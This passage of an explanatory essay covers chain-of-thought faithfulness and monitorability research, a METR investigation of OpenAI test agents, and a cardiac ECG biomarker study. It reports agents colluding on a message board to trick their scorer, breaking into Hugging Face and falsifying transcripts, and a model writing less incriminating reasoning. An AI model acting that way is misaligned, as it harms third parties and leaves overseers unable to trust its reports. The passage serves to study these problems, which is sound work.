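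This argument shows that long reasoning must pass through the text, but not that people will be able to read it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt in which language models encoded reasoning steps in text that people could not interpret. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Neither guarantees faithfulness, because a model could copy an answer and then write a clear, complete argument for it.

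### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a network. They add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned biases introduced through the prompt. In one version, the prompt began with several solved multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave plausible arguments for the answer the bias favoured.

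Those models were not trained to reason at length. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two models that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's data, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In its written reasoning, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

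Written reasoning can mislead by denying a hint as well as by leaving it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model used a hint in a question but wrote that it saw none. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

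### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it 10,276 times. On average, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint also mattered:

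| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 77.7% |
| "Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation" | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young's suggested explanations are that his hints were more explicit, his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader and the model may have been updated.

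The result also depends on how the written reasoning is judged. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method began by accepting any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and gave an average of 82.6%. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the first method gave 68.3% and the second gave 98.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the second method but could fail the first.

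Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Young ran each question without a hint only once, and a model can change its answer between two runs of the same prompt. A chance switch to the hinted answer would count as an unfaithful explanation. Such switches matter most for the claim about an earlier conversation, where only 650 of 5,976 answers switched.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's public model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

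### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any short text about a large computation must omit most of it. They ran the usual test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. When they replaced the whole chain of thought in these cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The text had therefore helped produce those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

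Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 explanations. They take this as evidence that the single explanations were incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would have about the same chance, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. Someone investigating a particular decision also has just one explanation to read. For the hints that did not involve a person's opinion, sampling more explanations barely raised the chance of a mention.

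An incomplete explanation can be enough for some purposes, such as checking a proof, which requires only the steps on the page. But an applicant who suspects that a bank's model used their nationality needs to know about the kind of influence that written reasoning leaves out.

### When the model needs the text

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defends written reasoning more strongly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It points out that the hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing out any reasoning. A chain of thought is more like a scratchpad than a report, so it should be most informative when a model can't do the task without it.

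To test this, METR's researchers used mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how often a model could work out each clue without writing any reasoning. If a model answered one of the problems correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

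They also used two standards of faithfulness, one strict and one relaxed. Suppose a clue reads "the answer is 7 + 8 × 2". A model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This text fails the strict standard because it misstates where the numbers came from. It meets the relaxed standard, which accepts a text that either mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out.

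The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with hard clues. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful chains of thought in 21,272 runs with clues that required written steps. Another language model, which saw the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not.

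These results support monitoring chains of thought for complicated plans, but give less support for monitoring rare ones. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, a million runs would produce 993 correct alarms and about 38,000 false ones. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The results also don't show that monitoring would catch influences that need no written steps, such as a bias towards one group of applicants, which could act in a single pass.

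### Newer models that reveal less

The models in METR's test date from 2025, and written reasoning may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that its chain of thought gave less evidence of misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information.

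OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found the model less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's more detailed report to show that monitorability also fell in the company's standard tests. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits METR's distinction, although a more capable model can probably do more without writing out its reasoning.

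A different design could weaken the argument from layers more directly. According to Fortune (2026), Astra is a looped model, which passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 100-layer model could loop three times, it could finish the 300-step problem without writing anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that models which reason in internal activity instead of words limit what people can see, even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

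### How people explain themselves

People also give confident explanations that miss the real cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. The study resembles a hint test, since the experimenters knew of an influence and checked whether the explanations mentioned it.

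In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

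These experiments show that people can give a sincere and plausible explanation without knowing what caused their choice, so a model's explanation isn't trustworthy just because it sounds like a person's. But the experiments don't show that people never know their own reasons. Choosing between identical stockings or similar faces takes little deliberation, whereas someone who does long division on paper leaves a record of steps they actually used.

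The similarity also doesn't mean models and people go wrong in the same way. A model's explanation is easier to check than a shopper's, because investigators can rerun the model without the hint but can't return the shopper to the moment before the choice.

### Rebuilding events from logs

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, sometimes for hours. Its log, or transcript, can record every command, its result and the chain of thought between commands. If software outside the agent's control writes the log, investigators can find out what the agent did without relying on its own account. EU law will require some systems to keep records of events, but working out what happened from those records can be a large task.

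In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents had done and why. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the case at OpenAI's offices for six days.

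The researchers' two main records were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which they sorted and partly reassembled. They then traced messages to the actions that had posted them, so they could see which agent had sent a message and what reasoning came before it. The tracing also confirmed that a name on the board usually belonged to a single agent.

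The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The collection covered a little over 90% of the activity because many transcripts had gaps.

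### What the logs reveal about motives

To study motives, the researchers had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label one or more reasons in each agent's chain of thought. Ninety-seven agents wanted to learn about or gain access to the scorer, the program that would grade their tasks, according to these labels. Eighty-nine wanted to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The AI systems put the scorer first for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts first for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

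The agents' actions support this account. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they had spent days looking for ways to trick the scorer before the attack began. Their messages to each other were about the same problem. These actions and messages are better evidence than a chain of thought alone, because they don't depend on the agents' descriptions of their reasons.

Still, a written reason may not be what caused an agent to join, as the hint experiments show. One test would be to tell the agents exactly how the scorer worked, rerun them, and see whether fewer joined. METR could not do this with the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to do so.

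The records were not fully reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to detect.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used in about 5% of the agents under investigation. It missed a large amount of data for an early graph, and one of its reports described nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made METR's account of the agents too charitable. The researchers checked what they could by hand and expect some errors remain.

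Even a clear event in the logs can go unexplained. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

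## Turning a machine's pattern into human knowledge

Even when nobody can reconstruct how a model reached its output, researchers may find a cue it relied on. If people can see and measure that cue, they can test it on new cases without the model. Yamashita's group tried this for retinal photographs, using quantities that doctors could already name. Those quantities gave less than half the separation between men and women that Google's network achieved. A study of heart tracings, published in *Nature* in June 2026, used a second model to draw the unknown cue.

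### Predicting sudden cardiac death

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 Americans a year, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. An implanted defibrillator can detect a deadly heart rhythm and stop it with a shock, but doctors have to know in advance who needs one. Their standard marker is the ejection fraction, an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Most people who die suddenly never had it measured. Two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low ejection fraction never deliver a life-saving shock.

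In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network to use an ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG) to predict sudden death within a year. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity for ten seconds from twelve angles, called leads. They obtained all 441,614 ECGs recorded in the Swedish region of Halland from 2010 to 2016 and linked them to death certificates. They counted a death as sudden if its cause was cardiac or ill-defined and it happened outside hospital or within 24 hours of admission.

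To guard against overfitting, they put 40% of the patients in a "lockbox" before any analysis and opened it only after *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. Until then, they trained the network on 30% of patients and tested it on another 30%, where its AUC was 0.837. They then retrained it on all 60% and applied it without changes to the lockbox patients under 80 who had no defibrillator. Its AUC there was 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard score of heart-disease risk.

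The network's high-risk group was 2.2% of the sample, and 7.0% of its members died suddenly within a year, compared with 4.6% of patients with a low ejection fraction. The researchers based the group's size on six defibrillator trials, in which the median rate of sudden death among patients without the device was 4.9% a year. They chose the largest group for which the low end of the rate's plausible range, 4.9% to 9.5%, was no lower than that median.

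These percentages are calculated per ECG, so a patient with several ECGs is counted several times. The range is wide because only 143 people in the lockbox died suddenly. The figures also imply that the high-risk group contained only about a quarter of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death.

The ejection fraction had not identified 86.1% of the network's high-risk group as high-risk, in part because many of these patients had never had an ultrasound. In the earlier test set, figures in the study's *Peer Review File* imply that about half of the high-risk ECGs came from patients with no measurement. But the network also identified risk that the ultrasound had missed. Among patients with a normal measurement, those in the network's high-risk group died suddenly at a rate of 6.4% a year. The rate was 10.7% when both markers indicated high risk, so the ejection fraction still adds information.

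### Tests in the United States and Taiwan

The researchers next applied the network, unchanged, to 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego. These records didn't include causes of death, so they tested whether the network predicted diagnoses of the two rhythms that cause most preventable sudden deaths, ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia. Its AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.717 for the same diagnoses in Sweden. Of the 2.2% of American ECGs that the network rated riskiest, 29.1% were followed by such a diagnosis within a year, compared with 3.8% of all the American ECGs.

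A network rarely does better outside the country where it was trained, as this one did in the United States. One likely reason is that American hospitals get paid more when they document these heart rhythms, so they miss fewer. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have a diagnosis on record. Americans also vary more in how healthy their hearts are, which makes them easier to rank by risk.

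When the network was applied to American patients, its ranking of them was more reliable than its risk estimates. The cut-off chosen in Sweden put 3.4% of American ECGs in the high-risk group in the final version, but 22.6% in the version that the reviewers saw, even though that version's AUC was nearly as good. A hospital adopting the network would therefore need to check the cut-off on its own patients.

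The third test checked whether the network had learned about deadly rhythms in particular. Strokes and lung failure can be wrongly recorded as heart deaths on death certificates, so a network trained on them might just recognise very ill people. Staff at a hospital in Taipei had investigated 257 cardiac arrests individually and attributed 96 to an abnormal rhythm. Using ECGs recorded before the arrest, typically about a year earlier, the network distinguished these 96 patients from 4,011 other emergency patients with an AUC of 0.767. For arrests with other causes, which served as a placebo outcome, the AUC was 0.582. The network is much better at predicting arrests caused by an abnormal rhythm, though it does slightly better than chance on the others.

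One reviewer thought these foreign comparisons "forced", because they involved different outcomes and different kinds of patients, and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The researchers replied that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is reliable, so success on several is more convincing. That is a fair answer to the worry about definitions, but the American and Taiwanese figures are still hard to compare with the Swedish ones.

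### Whether treatment would help

A high risk of sudden death doesn't guarantee that a defibrillator will help. Obermeyer and colleagues compared high-risk Swedish patients who had one with those who didn't, allowing for age, sex and the general difference between people with and without defibrillators. High-risk patients with the device died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected. As a check, they repeated the calculation for patients with a low ejection fraction and got a reduction of 67.5%, within the 50–88% range found in randomised trials.

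The results for deaths from all causes suggest that the comparison is still biased. High-risk patients with defibrillators had 3.6 fewer sudden deaths per 100 than those without, but 12.6 fewer deaths of any kind. A device that only corrects heart rhythm is unlikely to prevent so many other deaths. More likely, doctors tend to implant it in high-risk patients who are otherwise well enough to benefit.

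High-risk patients were also very ill in general. The study's regression implies that, after adjusting for age and sex, about 36% of those without a defibrillator died of any cause within a year, and about 7% died suddenly. Many would therefore have died even with a working device. Obermeyer and colleagues call for a randomised trial and note that many earlier markers failed to identify patients who benefit.

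### Morphing a heartbeat

The network's output didn't show what a dangerous ECG looks like. A heat map could show which part of a heartbeat mattered, but not what was unusual about it. Comparing the ECGs of people who died suddenly with everyone else's doesn't help much either. Two people's ECGs differ in many ways unrelated to risk, and even in the high-risk group, about 93% of ECGs were not followed by a sudden death within a year, so most of the dangerous-looking ECGs are grouped with those of people who didn't die suddenly.

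The researchers therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a single heartbeat into 512 numbers and then redraws it from them. For each of 56 randomly chosen beats from real patients, they calculated how a small change to each number would affect the risk predicted by the first network. They moved the numbers slightly in the direction that raised the risk, redrew the beat and repeated this until the beat ranked among the riskiest tenth, or up to 2,000 times. The final image shows how the same patient's heartbeat would look if the first network predicted a high risk from it.

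Small changes made directly to the recording might have raised the predicted risk without any visible difference, as in an adversarial example. Changing the 512 numbers instead makes large, visible changes more likely, because the autoencoder can produce only shapes similar to the heartbeats it has learned.

Most of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, such as left axis deviation, a known sign of heart disease in which the heart's average electrical direction rotates to the left. But the researchers knew of no earlier description of one change, which they call slurring. Each beat produces a tall spike as the ventricles contract. In a lead called aVL, the low-risk beat fell steeply from the top of this spike to a sharp dip below the baseline, while the high-risk version sloped down gradually and had no dip.

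### How much the slur explains

To test the slur without the network, the researchers took the readings between the peak and the end of the spike and calculated the average size of the change from each reading to the next, and how much those changes themselves changed. Low values indicate slurring. Suppose the readings are 10, 2, −4 and 0 in a sharp beat and 10, 7, 4 and 1 in a slurred one. The first measure is 6 for the sharp beat and 3 for the slurred one, and the second is 6 and 0.

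Both measures predicted sudden death only weakly. According to the *Peer Review File*, each had an AUC of 0.58 on its own in the earlier Swedish test set, where the full network had 0.84. Among the 1.8% of ECGs that each measure ranked riskiest, about 1.5% preceded a sudden death, compared with 6.1% for the network and 0.5% for all ECGs.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a way to express how much a simple model captures. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that the model achieves:

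Completeness = (error of naive guess − error of model) / (error of naive guess − lowest possible error)

If we use 1 − AUC as the error and treat the network as the best possible predictor, the completeness of either slur measure is (0.50 − 0.42) / (0.50 − 0.16), or about 24%. Some of the missing 76% comes from signs that cardiologists already knew, which the network also responds to. The two measures are also rough, and a better description of the slur might capture more.

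A reviewer was surprised that a change in one lead should matter so much, so the researchers trained twelve new networks, each on a single lead. The one for aVL reached an AUC of 0.79, so this lead contains far more information about risk than the slur measures capture. The networks for the other leads did about as well, with AUCs from 0.78 to 0.82. The slur measures also worked slightly better in another lead, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.63. People can see the slur most easily in aVL, but the pattern behind it seems to affect the whole heart.

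The slur also helps predict risk beyond what doctors can already measure. After adjusting for left axis deviation, heart rate and other standard quantities, the researchers found that a drop of one standard deviation in the first measure was associated with a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly risk of sudden death. Axis deviation had an effect of similar size. After the same adjustment, the second measure was not a statistically significant predictor of sudden death, though it still predicted diagnoses of dangerous rhythms. The results in Taiwan were in the same direction but not significant, probably because cases were few.

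The researchers say they highlight the slur to suggest a biological cause, not to replace the network. A sign that raises risk only slightly can still be useful for that, because it may point to the process that kills people.

### From the waveform to a cause

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the process is fibrosis, a build-up of collagen, which doesn't conduct electricity, between heart-muscle cells. An electrical wave travels straight across a healthy sheet of muscle. If collagen is scattered through the sheet, the wave splits repeatedly, and more and more of it travels sideways. A lead pointing along the original direction would record a signal that fades gradually instead of ending sharply. Scattered waves can also plausibly set off a deadly rhythm, so fibrosis could explain both the slur and the deaths.

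They looked for evidence in existing heart scans from a few of the patients. Reviewers who didn't know the patients' predicted risk found faint, diffuse signs of scarring significantly more often in the tenth with the highest risk. Obermeyer and Gossen report in *The reinvention of medicine with AI* that such signs appeared in 33% of high-risk patients and in none of the others.

This is weak support for the hypothesis. The researchers grouped the patients by the network's overall prediction, so the scarring may be associated with some part of that prediction other than the slur. These patients are also unusual, because doctors order heart scans for particular reasons. Scans often miss diffuse fibrosis, so only a biopsy of the heart can confirm it. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the hypothesis as speculative and acknowledge that others had already linked fibrosis to sudden death.

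Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for cardiac-arrest prevention and had no part in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before such findings help decide who gets a defibrillator. Obermeyer advises against implanting a defibrillator because of the network's output alone, and suggests using the network to choose people for further tests. His group plans to have high-risk people and some low-risk ones wear ECG monitors for two to four weeks to look for dangerous rhythms.

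The researchers have not released the network's weights, so independent groups can't yet check it on their own patients. When a reviewer expressed disappointment, the researchers said they were unsure how European privacy law applies. The slur is easier to check because anyone with ECGs and a record of later deaths can calculate the two measures. Obermeyer is also chief science officer of Dandelion Health, the company that supplied the American data.

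### Faces and detention decisions

Mullainathan, who co-wrote the heart study, had already used morphing to study judges. In 2024, he and the economist Jens Ludwig reported that a network given only a defendant's police photograph could account for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions to jail people before trial. They wanted to know which features of the face mattered.

The researchers used a generative model to morph faces so that the predicted chance of detention changed, and showed pairs of these faces to ordinary participants. The participants guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of detention, found out whether they were right, and described the difference in their own words. A common answer was that one person looked better groomed. The researchers then morphed faces without changing how well groomed they looked, and this time participants noticed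 that some faces were heavier or fuller.

Other people then rated real police photographs for these two qualities. Judges were less likely to detain defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced, even after the researchers accounted for race and for facial traits that psychologists had already studied. As with the slur, the two descriptions capture only part of what the network uses.

Because the network learned to predict what judges do, the finding is about judges and doesn't show that badly groomed defendants are more dangerous. It also doesn't prove that grooming itself sways judges, who may be reacting to something associated with it, such as how a defendant dresses or behaves in court.

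### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people a pattern that nobody could put into words. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and looked for directions in the network's activity that distinguished the lines of play the program chose from weaker alternatives.

Most such directions would be useless to a human player, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from example positions and then choose AlphaZero's moves in new ones. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's play better, since those were more likely to be new to people.

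Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and all four did better when they tried new positions. This is encouraging, because these players had little left to learn from other people. But we can't tell from a before-and-after comparison of four players how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from getting used to the type of puzzle. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could improve by imitating its style without understanding why the moves are good.

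### The common procedure and where it fails

The three studies follow the same steps.

| Step | Heart tracings | Faces | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Sudden death within a year | A judge's decision | The best move |
| Vary | Morph a heartbeat towards higher risk | Morph a face towards detention | Contrast strong and weak lines of play |
| Name | Researchers describe the slur | Participants describe the difference | No name, only example positions |
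| Test again | Measure slurring in real ECGs | Have other people rate real photographs | Give players new positions |

The last step tests whether the named cue predicts the outcome in real data, which protects against mistakes in the earlier steps. A generative model may produce something that never occurs in real patients, and people may name a visible change that merely accompanies the important one. In either case, the cue should fail the test. But the test can't reveal a cue that the earlier steps missed. An autoencoder tends to smooth away fine detail, so its images may never show the faint cues that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs.

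The procedure works best when a few large changes account for most of the prediction. Liang cites several studies in which short economic formulas were nearly complete, for example in predicting what people will pay for simple lotteries. In such cases, people can learn almost everything a flexible model would find.

It works worst for a pattern with no short description. In the earlier example of 400 independent weak cues, a morph that turned a typical healthy case into a typical patient would have to change every cue by 0.1 standard deviations. Each change would be too small to notice among the ordinary differences between people, so an observer would have nothing to name. Exaggerating the changes might make some of them visible, but a handful of cues predicts far less than all 400, so anyone who wanted the full accuracy would still need the model.

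### Whether an opaque model can give understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can understand something better by using a model they don't understand. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent, limits understanding more than the model's opacity does. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding. A network trained to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs has no such support, because it may be relying on grooming or pose.

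Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding. They argue that scientists also need to understand the model to explain why something happens. The heart study supports their argument. The placebo test in Taiwan reduced link uncertainty by showing that the network responds mainly to a risk of rhythm problems, but it didn't explain those problems. Cardiologists had a candidate explanation only after they saw something in the morphs that they could reason about.

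In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede separates how scientists come up with an idea from how they justify it. Scientists can use an opaque network to decide where to look, and its opacity does no harm if the evidence for the resulting idea comes from elsewhere. In mathematics, for example, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network in 2021 to predict one property of knots from several others, then checked which inputs it relied on most. This led mathematicians to a conjecture. Their first version had counterexamples, but they proved a corrected one, and a reader can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

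By Duede's distinction, evidence about the slur doesn't depend on the network, because researchers can measure the slur and compare it with deaths directly. If biopsies confirm that fibrosis causes it, that explanation will also rest on evidence from outside the network. Choosing patients by the network's full prediction does depend on the network, since most of its accuracy comes from cues that the slur measures don't capture. The prediction itself would be the reason for treating someone, so doctors would need a trial showing that patients chosen this way live longer with a defibrillator.
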